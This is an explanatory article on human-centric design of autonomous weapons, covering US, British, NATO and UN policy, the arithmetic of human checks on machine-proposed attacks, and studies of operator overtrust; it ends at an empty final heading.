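# Human-centric design of autonomous weapons and whether it reduces harm

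## What does human-centric design mean for a weapon that chooses its targets?

Human-centric design means shaping a machine around the abilities, limits and interests of people. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. When engineers apply human-centric design to such a weapon, they usually have in mind the soldiers who switch it on, watch it and can stop it. They give those soldiers clear displays, explanations of the machine's choices, training and a way to halt an attack. The engineers hope that the soldiers will make fewer mistakes and that the weapon will therefore wrongly harm fewer people, but reducing soldiers' mistakes does not guarantee less wrongful harm.

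Suppose an operator sits at the console of an air-defence battery. The radar picks up a fast object, the software labels it an incoming missile, and a twelve-second countdown starts on the screen. Friendly aircraft are returning on nearly the same bearing, and an airline route crosses the sector. The operator sees the object only as a symbol with a speed, an altitude and the software's label.

The battery's design and the mode the commander chose determine what happens if the operator does nothing. In one mode, the battery holds its fire until the operator presses a button; in another, it fires when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it. Other weapons have no such console. A drone, for example, may be searching for targets by itself an hour after launch, with no radio link.

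### Who selects the target

People who write about these weapons call the three arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The loop is the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. An operator in the loop must act before the weapon attacks. An operator on the loop watches and can intervene, and nobody can intervene when humans are out of the loop.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines an autonomous weapon much as above but uses slightly different categories. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An AI decision-support system is separate from all of these. It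 is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is inexact because the loop phrases describe what a person can do during the attack, whereas the American categories depend on who selected the target. A pilot who picks out a particular ship and releases a homing missile at it has used a semi-autonomous weapon, even if nobody can call the missile back. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets and time its own shot, so long as the operator selects the target. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group that an operator can select, but not a model of tank in general.

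The same hardware can also fall into more than one category. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. A weapon's users may allow it much less autonomy than it is capable of.

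States have not agreed on a binding definition of such weapons, but on 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a description by consensus. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the description covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair called this a "working characterization" and stressed that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the wording as descriptive and as leaving future understandings open.

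A test based on capability makes some weapons hard to classify. The Altius would seem to fall within the description if it needs an operator's consent only because of a setting that its user can switch off, however cautiously its owners run it. Networks are even harder to classify. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the part that detects a target and the part that attacks it may change with the circumstances, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination is "the weapon". A designer who wants to serve the operator of such a network must therefore first identify the operator.

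The experts' text has not led to treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the convention's review conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. The American definitions are also under revision. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days.

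### From the cockpit to the weapon console

Engineers once designed displays to show whatever they thought essential, and operators adapted. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, dates the shift away from this to the 1980s, when designers began to ask first what the operator needed to know and do. In one of her examples, researchers found that operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", putting it where the mission required, and had little interest in steering the aircraft. Designers therefore looked for interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. Operators gave up much of their manual control of the aircraft but gained better control of the camera.

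The best-known early statement of human-centric design comes from aviation. In 1991, Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA, argued that pilots must stay in command of a flight because they bear responsibility for it. He reasoned that commanding any process requires being involved in it, which in turn requires being informed. Cockpit automation therefore had to be predictable, and pilots had to be able to monitor it.

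The International Organization for Standardization later turned the approach into a general procedure, ISO 9241-210. Designers study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, specify what the users need, build a version, test it with them and repeat the process. ISO 9241-210 uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" to include people whom a system affects but who never use it, though it acknowledges that in practice many people treat the terms as synonyms. The difference is slight for office software, but it matters for a weapon because the people most affected are the ones it hits.

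In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a machine can be highly automated and still leave a person in control. He rates automation and human control on two separate scales, whereas engineers had long used a single scale from manual operation to full automation, on which more of one meant less of the other. A digital camera scores high on both of his scales because it sets focus and exposure itself, while the photographer frames the picture, sees the result and can override the settings. A bicycle offers much human control and little automation, and an airbag does the reverse.

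Shneiderman shows that high automation and high control can coexist, but not that they can do so everywhere. Weapons are a hard case because the operator at the battery has twelve seconds and no second attempt, while the photographer has time and can retake the picture. This makes the battery more like the airbag, which works without a person because no person could react fast enough. A designer can still give the operator real control over such a battery, but much of that control has to be exercised beforehand, when people decide which sector it defends and what it may treat as a missile.

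### What can go wrong in the operator's head

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for the operator's grasp of what is going on. The standard account, which Puscas takes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. At the battery, the operator has to notice the new track, then realise that its speed and course would fit a returning friendly jet as well as a missile, and finally foresee where the object will be when the countdown ends. An operator can notice the track without understanding what it might be, and a display that merely adds more symbols doesn't fix that.

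Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. An operator who trusts an air-defense battery too much lets it fire at things it has misidentified, while one who trusts it too little may stop it from shooting down a real missile. Software that labels nearly every radar track correctly over a year may do far worse when a friendly jet's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, is broken. An operator who knows only the yearly average will trust the label too much in that case.

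Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes it as excessive trust that leads to complacency in people who overestimate the machine's accuracy or do not know how accurate it is. The same work treats poor knowledge of the weapon and poor awareness of its surroundings as separate problems, which is useful because training might teach operators how the software works without making them readier to contradict it.

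Some specialists doubt that design can remove these difficulties. Puscas reports that many experts in cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and complex machines work together, think a good interface only hides a weapon's complexity from the user and doesn't reduce it to a manageable level.

### Which harms count

The harms at issue are mistaken attacks on civilians, friendly fire and excessive collateral damage. If the operator at an air-defense battery allows the wrong shot, it may hit an airliner or a returning friendly jet. Even if the target is a real missile, intercepting it may scatter wreckage over a town. The Department of Defense groups these harms under the term "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

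The law of armed conflict starts from the people under attack. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilian objects or civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

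The official term and the legal duties only partly overlap. Friendly fire is an unintended engagement, but the legal duties protect civilians and do not cover an attacker's own troops. Conversely, a weapon may hit exactly the building its commander meant to attack and kill the people inside, when a proper check would have shown that only families lived there. A count of unintended engagements could miss these deaths because the weapon did what its commander and operator intended.

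### Three meanings of "human-centric"

"Human-centric design" has at least three meanings, which causes much of the confusion around the phrase. In the engineering tradition from Billings to Shneiderman, it means serving the operator. A weapon is human-centric if the person at the console can understand, watch and stop it.

Diplomats and military lawyers often use similar language more broadly, to cover human decisions along the whole chain from design to launch. Engineers decide what the weapon will recognise as a target, testers decide whether it works well enough, and commanders decide where and for how long to use it. On this view, a weapon can be human-centric even if nobody is watching it. Puscas quotes a principle that the government experts adopted in 2019, which allows for interaction between people and machines at various stages of a weapon's life. Türkiye's delegate took the same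 line in September 2026, saying in the United Nations transcript that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. States and scholars disagree about what this standard requires. The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security notes that the US mission to the United Nations described this wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the circumstances.

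The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation and guardian of the laws of war, used the phrase "a human-centred approach" in the title of a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict. The committee is concerned first with the people war affects, including those a weapon may strike. It also wants human control and judgment over decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. The purpose of that control is to protect those people and uphold the legal duties owed to them, and the operator's comfort or performance matters only so far as it serves that purpose.

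A design can do well by one of these meanings and badly by another, for example by serving a weapon's operators but doing nothing for civilians. A commander might order an attack on every vehicle that uses a certain road after dark. The crew have an excellent display, understand the weapon perfectly, and can stop it at any moment. They watch it destroy a farmer's truck without stopping it, because the order led them to expect a truck on that road.

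The Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s, seeks out and destroys radar transmitters. People decided in advance what kind of object it would attack, and a commander chooses where to send it, but no operator selects the particular radar it hits. Over empty desert, bystanders might be safer with such a weapon than with a tired crew interpreting a hundred ambiguous tracks, but near a town they might not be.

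Targeting decisions can also become outdated before the weapon arrives. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Someone chose the target carefully, but it is uncertain whether that choice still covers each tank the drones now find on their own.

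Protecting bystanders can put the operator at greater risk. An air-defence battery that holds fire whenever its software cannot identify a target with confidence would spare some airliners and friendly jets. It would also let through some missiles, which may be heading for the crew or a city behind them. The Department of Defense states that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

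## What must designers now provide for the operator?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires American designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets more specific requirements for the console, the technology behind it, the operator's training and the weapon's tests.

### The console

A trained operator must be able to understand the interface easily. The Department of Defense gives the example of an interface that clearly shows which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself. At the air-defence battery, the screen would have to show whether the missile launches when the twelve-second countdown ends or only when the operator presses the button. An operator who confuses the two modes might do nothing, believing that the missile won't launch.

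The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". That presumably includes the battery's mode and whether the radar is working, but it is less clear whether it includes how unsure the software is about a label. A screen could correctly show that every component works while the software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile.

Finally, operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. This is easy to arrange for a battery's automatic-fire mode, but harder for a drone that has been out of radio range for an hour. One of the department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, goes further and requires engineers to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle does not require the operator to have that ability, so an automatic cut-out might satisfy it.

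All these interface rules assume a trained operator, so a cluttered display may meet them if crews spend long enough learning it. The armed services must certify that operators have trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that crews and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action against it.

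### Explainable by whom?

Under the directive, a weapon's technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Those personnel could be engineers or accident investigators, so the directive does not require software that explains itself to the operator. If an engineer needs a week to work out why the battery mistook an airliner for a missile, that explanation comes too late for an operator who had twelve seconds to act.

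Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, takes the broader reading, that the clause obliges operators to explain how and why the machine acts, at the time and afterwards. He doubts that modern machine learning will always allow this, and expects the Pentagon may have to grant exceptions and rely more on audits after the event. C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published the monograph, puts more weight on explanations. In a passage Deveraux quotes, Pfaff argues that they probably matter more for trust than accuracy does, because they let commanders assess risk and adjust their controls as conditions change. His argument assumes that explanations help people notice mistakes, which experiments can test.

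### Limits on time and place

A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

Deveraux takes this to mean that a weapon without guidance must destroy itself or return to base, and he complains that the rule burdens units with poor communications. But the directive requires the weapon to end the engagement without specifying what it must do next. A drone that broke off an attack and kept circling would seem to comply.

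The rule also depends on how widely the commander draws the limits, and older American projects show why that matters. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army fired artillery shells that each released two submunitions on parachutes. Each submunition scanned a patch of ground about 150 metres across for armoured vehicles, so the gunner's aim largely determined what it could hit. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was meant to search a much larger area and find its own targets. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence cited by Deveraux, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

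### Testing and approval

Tests must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a programme cannot disregard a wrong shot in a trial merely because the operator misread the screen.

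However, the directive sets no pass mark, such as a minimum share of the machine's wrong target proposals that operators must stop or a maximum time for halting an attack. It assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without such thresholds, one programme might test its crews mostly on clear radar tracks and another on friendly jets with broken transponders, and both might call their tests realistic.

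Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they must check that the design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must verify that trials have shown that the interface and training allow appropriate judgment.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that target objects, not people, to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks. The battery in the example would probably be exempt, but the rules on interfaces, training and testing would still apply to it. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

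### What the directive leaves open

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and no clause requires a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A designer might satisfy the general rule with a button that the operator presses before every shot, or with a planning tool in which a commander marks out a search area before launch. The senior reviewers decide whether either is enough.

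Outsiders can hardly check those decisions. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Members of Congress have drafted a rule, reproduced in the ETO AGORA collection of AI laws and bills, that would require the secretary of defence to notify congressional committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice would include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon.

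AI decision-support systems are a larger gap. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems to leave out software that ranks buildings for a targeting staff. Yet the staff may face the same problem as the operator at the battery, who must decide quickly whether to believe a machine. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating the whole chain that finds and attacks a target as a weapon system, and rewriting the definitions to match.

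### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update on 5 June, with a deadline of about 3 September and annual reviews after that. No revised text was publicly known by early December.

The memorandum could push the revision in either direction. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum forbids arrangements that would let a company disable an AI system on which American troops depend, so manufacturers cannot keep their own off switch, regardless of what stop control they give the operator.

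A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defence, warning that a rushed update could weaken testing and cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked what would protect American troops from autonomous weapons and from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems, and whether the Pentagon had assigned staff to work on civilian harm. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum more favourably, seeing its demand for rigorous testing as a departure from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. The memorandum supports both readings because it requires speed and rigour without ranking them.

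Congress may decide some of what designers must provide. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has drafted detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and would leave it more discretion.

### Britain and NATO

"Human-centricity" is the first of five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI. Officials must assess an AI system's good and bad effects, throughout its life, on people, including the ministry's own personnel, civilians and the targets of military action. This is much closer to the Red Cross's use of "human-centred" than to the cockpit engineers' use. American reviewers also have to consider people who are not targets, but the directive ties that check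 to what the commander and operator intend.

The other British principles cover the operator. Relevant people must understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. The ministry must also define how people exercise control. It rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one. Joint Service Publication 936, which the ministry issued in November 2024, turns the principles into internal rules, one of which requires project teams to assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life.

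NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, which matters most for the operator, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording resembles that of the American AI principles, adopted a year earlier. The NATO principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to apply them to its own weapons.

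### Rules for using the weapon

Deveraux thinks American policy concentrates on the wrong stage. He argues that the directive explains at length how to develop a weapon and get it approved, but gives little guidance to the commander who must decide whether to launch it. One of its few rules on use requires people to employ these weapons "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and other applicable rules, a requirement that would suit any weapon. By his count, the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the short document.

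The complaint is mostly fair. The directive regulates use to some extent, since it requires the services to certify operators and requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. But it does not specify which level of command may launch an autonomous weapon, or how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux proposes to address these omissions with four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

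Certification would build on the duty to train. One organisation would be responsible for doctrine and training, and the US Army would create a formal qualification for operators of autonomous weapons. Deveraux suggests copying the Army's training for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes, which combines coursework with graded simulated missions. The Pentagon has since begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which might take responsibility for doctrine and training. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the planners intended to give the services directions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026 and want the command to begin operating by October 2027.

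His second pillar, authority, is the most contentious. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to declare that a properly trained and certified staff has exercised appropriate human judgment once it has planned a lawful attack. Nobody would need to watch the weapon after launch. Division headquarters or a joint task force might control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could launch less controversial ones. In his view, a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a task and choose when and where to use it. Many critics deny that control before launch is enough.

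Restrictions would vary with the mission. A policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. The second ban would have spared the farmer whose truck was on the wrong road after dark. But Deveraux worries that sweeping bans would make the weapons less useful, and prefers a checklist that staff complete for each operation. Staff would set flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets for each phase and the longest time the weapon may go without human contact, and explain why the mission warrants an autonomous weapon. He also accepts that commanders may act on less certain identification when the enemy is overrunning a position, so the checklist would not guarantee bystanders the same protection in every attack.

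Accountability concerns what happens after mistakes, which Deveraux regards as inevitable. Units would have to report each incident and investigate it with a team that includes technical experts. Designers and trainers would learn from a shared database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. This adds to the designer's task, because investigators would have little to examine if a weapon kept no record of what it detected and why it fired.

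His framework is human-centric in the broad sense that diplomats use. It would improve the preparation of an attack, but it requires very little that would help an operator notice partway through that the attack is going wrong.

### What states have agreed

International texts are vaguer still, and those described here do not specify what an operator's console must provide. The UN expert group's September 2026 description only identifies the weapons under discussion. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and should train its operators adequately. Under a 2019 principle, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

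Jurist reports that the group will spend 2027 and 2028 on the instrument that the November review conference agreed to, and that governments will decide only at the end whether it should bind them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one, but the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. The Red Cross again asked for rules that preserve "meaningful human control", but that phrase may be dropped during drafting. Deveraux notes that in 2024 Russia called it inappropriate for the talks because it had no general relation to law.

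The law of armed conflict still binds states whatever the group produces, but designers must rely on national policy to know what to build. The tests in the table are suggestions, and none of the sources prescribes them.

| Measure | Source | Binding? | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable interface, status feedback, clear on and off procedures | Department of Defense | Yes, within the department | Pause a simulated attack and ask trained crews what the weapon will do if they do nothing; time how long they take to stop it |
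| Technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain | Department of Defense | Yes, within the department | Give them the logs of a misidentification and see whether they find the cause |
| Ending an engagement, or asking the operator, when the weapon cannot keep within its limits | Department of Defense | Yes, within the department | Jam navigation and radio near the boundary of a test range and count attacks beyond the limits |
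| Trained and certified operators | Department of Defense | Yes, within the department | Retest crews months later on cases in which the software is wrong |
| Assessment of effects on everyone the system may affect | British Ministry of Defence | Yes, within the ministry | Compare the harm to civilians that officials predicted with the harm later recorded |
| Ability to disengage or deactivate | NATO | No, a political commitment | Order a shutdown in mid-mission, with and without a working radio link |
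| Mission checklist and mishap database | Deveraux | No, a proposal | Compare mission orders with the weapons' own records and look for unreported incidents |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | UN expert group, 2023 | No | Inspect the settings before launch and compare them with where and what the weapon attacked |

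## How often does a human check stop a wrong attack?

The number of wrong attacks that go ahead depends on how many attacks the machine proposes, how often it is wrong, and the catch rate, which is the share of its wrong proposals that the operator stops. The American directive sets no minimum catch rate, so outsiders can infer little about this number from the presence of an operator.

### The arithmetic of a check

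Suppose that a machine proposes N attacks, that a share e of them are wrong, and that the operator stops a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong attacks that go ahead is then

N × e × (1 − d).

In a hypothetical example, a targeting system proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are wrong. The commander could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every attack whether the operator caught 60% of the wrong ones and let 40 through, or caught 20% and let 80 through.

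An operator can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every proposal, so the catch rate alone means little. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing how well people work with AI, argues that testers must measure both whether people catch the machine's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. Let r be the share of correct proposals that the operator rejects. The table applies several values of d and r to the same 1,000 invented proposals.

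| Operator | Catch rate (d) | Share of correct proposals rejected (r) | Wrong attacks that go ahead | Correct attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Hurried | 20% | 2% | 80 | 18 |
| Careful | 60% | 10% | 40 | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 900 |

The operator who tosses a coin has a higher catch rate than the hurried one without knowing anything about the targets, so the gap between d and r is a better sign of skill than the catch rate. The gap is zero for the coin-tosser, 18 percentage points for the hurried operator and 50 for the careful one. The careful operator still rejects more correct proposals than wrong ones, because correct proposals are nine times as common.

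The harm done by stopping a correct attack depends on the weapon. A staff that wrongly rejects a building as a target can often look at it again the next day, but if the operator of an air-defence battery wrongly rejects the label "missile", the missile may land. Suppose that a wrong attack does k times as much harm as stopping a correct one. The careful operator stops 60 wrong attacks and 90 correct ones, so the check reduces harm overall only if k is more than 1.5. If the machine improves so that only 10 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong, an operator with the same d and r stops 6 wrong attacks and 99 correct ones, and k has to exceed 16.5. A check of fixed quality therefore becomes harder to justify as machines improve, unless operators also learn to reject fewer correct proposals.

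### When more attacks cancel out the check

A check can lower the share of attacks that are wrong while the total number of wrong attacks rises. Compare a process without a check to one that has a check but proposes more attacks, and assume that the proposals are wrong equally often in both. The second process causes fewer wrong attacks only if the number of proposed attacks grows by a factor of less than

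1 / (1 − d).

With a catch rate of 60%, the break-even factor is 2.5. In the invented example, 2,500 proposals would include 250 wrong ones. The operator would stop 150 of these and 100 would go ahead, as many as when nobody checked the original 1,000 proposals. With a catch rate of 20%, the benefit disappears once the number of proposals grows by a quarter.

Designers are usually improving a check that already exists. If the machine's error rate stays the same, a better check reduces wrong attacks only when the number of proposals grows by a factor of less than (1 − old d) / (1 − new d), where d is the share of wrong proposals the check catches. For example, raising the catch rate from 20% to 60% halves the number of wrong attacks, but doubling the number of proposals cancels that gain. If the new system is also wrong only half as often as the old one, proposals can grow fourfold before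 the gain is gone.

There are at least two reasons to expect the number of attacks to grow. Software can find targets faster than people can, and a commander who trusts the human check may authorise attacks that would have seemed too risky without it.

The catch rate is also likely to fall as the workload grows, because the same crew has less time for each proposal. If, for example, the number of proposals triples to 3,000 and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the number of wrong attacks that go ahead rises sixfold, from 40 to 240.

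The formula gives every wrong attack the same weight, whether it hits an empty shed or a full apartment block. Operators who stop 60% of wrong attacks could therefore prevent much more than 60% of the harm if they hesitate most when many civilians are nearby, or much less if they mainly catch obvious and trivial mistakes.

### Mistakes that the operator cannot see

Operators can catch a mistake only if something they know conflicts with it. Suppose a friendly jet's transponder is broken, and the battery's software labels the jet a missile partly because it gets no identifying reply. The operator's screen also shows no reply, so even a careful check seems to confirm the label.

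When the person and the machine share faulty data, a human check can stop far fewer wrong attacks. Suppose that such data cause 70 of the 100 wrong proposals, and that the operator catches none of those but 90% of the other 30. The operator then catches 27% of all the wrong proposals, and perfect attention would raise that only to 30%. Another source of information, such as a flight plan or a radio call to the pilot, might expose many of the remaining 70.

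Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same mistakes. If two people each catch 60% of mistakes and their lapses are unrelated, together they catch 84%, because both miss only 16% (40% of 40%). But if they rely on the same faulty information and miss the same mistakes, together they catch 60%, the same as one person. A long chain of approvals may therefore look much safer than it is.

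### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure how much an operator contributes to an outcome. Their starting point is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. If an attack is certain to happen, or certain not to, its entropy is zero. If it is as likely as not, its entropy is one bit. For a weapon that labels objects and leaves the final say to an operator, the operator's share of causal responsibility is

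Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is whether the weapon attacks the object, and Y is the machine's label. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once someone knows the label. The share of the original uncertainty that remains is 0 if the operator always follows the machine, because the label then determines whether the weapon attacks, and 1 if the decision to attack is independent of the label.

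Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows each kind of label nine times in ten. Before anyone sees the label, an attack is as likely as not, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the label is known, the outcome is 90% predictable, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The operator's share is therefore 47%, which is not a percentage of decisions, since the operator overrules the machine only one time in ten.

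Douer and Meyer apply their formula to a simulated autonomous weapon in an environment where one object in five is a real target. They measure how well the person and the machine each tell targets from other objects by their "sensitivity", the distance in standard deviations between the average target and the average non-target as each perceives them. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is about 40% to 60% if both are good at the task and 60% to 80% if both are poor.

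The simulated operators are perfectly rational and know how good the machine is. They defer to it because that gives the best results, not because they are lazy or biased. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that operators may be blamed for outcomes they barely influenced.

They are right about the blame. But a small share does not show that the check is useless, because ResQu measures the operator's influence without regard to whether it is good. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score of 1. If a machine labels half of all objects as targets and 2% of the labels of each kind are wrong, an operator who overruled exactly those mistakes would have a perfect catch rate but a ResQu share of only 14%, even though one of those corrections might have prevented an attack on an airliner.

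The model also makes some generous assumptions, including that the person and the machine observe different, unrelated properties of each object, such as its appearance and its electronic signature. The operator at the battery sees little more than the software's own symbol, and so would presumably contribute less than the model predicts. Douer and Meyer also leave out time. Partly for that reason, an operator who must approve attacks gets the same score as one who can only veto them, even though the two roles are hardly equivalent with a twelve-second countdown.

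They also found that even when the machine is three times as sensitive, the operator's share can rise to between 40% and 50% if the operator weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the designers. For example, an operator who worries much more about shooting down an airliner than the designers did will quite often overrule a very capable machine.

### Following a machine that guesses

Unlike Douer and Meyer's operators, who know exactly how far to trust the machine, real people have to guess, and experiments suggest they can guess badly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 students and then 423 American adults online carry out simulated drone strikes. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a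 symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot disagreed with participants in a random half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, the students changed their answers 58% of the time and the online participants 67% of the time. The students were right in 72% of rounds at first, but their accuracy was 54% after the robot disagreed. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

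Uncertainty strongly affected whether students gave in to the robot. Those who stuck to their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in. People who thought the robot intelligent were also more likely to follow it. Its appearance mattered much less. A physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and people changed their minds only slightly more often with a chatty humanoid than with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text.

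Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If operators share this reluctance, they would resist a machine's mistaken advice to attack more than its mistaken advice not to attack.

It is debatable how much of this behaviour was automation bias. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and nobody told them during the task which answers had been right. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but also that its makers had programmed it to process such images. An unsure person can reasonably defer to a partner that seems competent. An operator who worked with the same machine for months would have a better chance of noticing that it was guessing.

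The reversal rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many wrong proposals a trained crew would let through. Some reversals corrected a mistake, because the robot was sometimes right by chance, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats. They do show that bad advice can make people less accurate than they would have been alone. The catch-rate formula leaves this effect out because it assumes that the machine proposes attacks and the person can only reject wrong ones. When people can also add targets or reverse a decision to hold fire, bad advice can lead to additional wrong attacks.

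### Who follows the advice, and when

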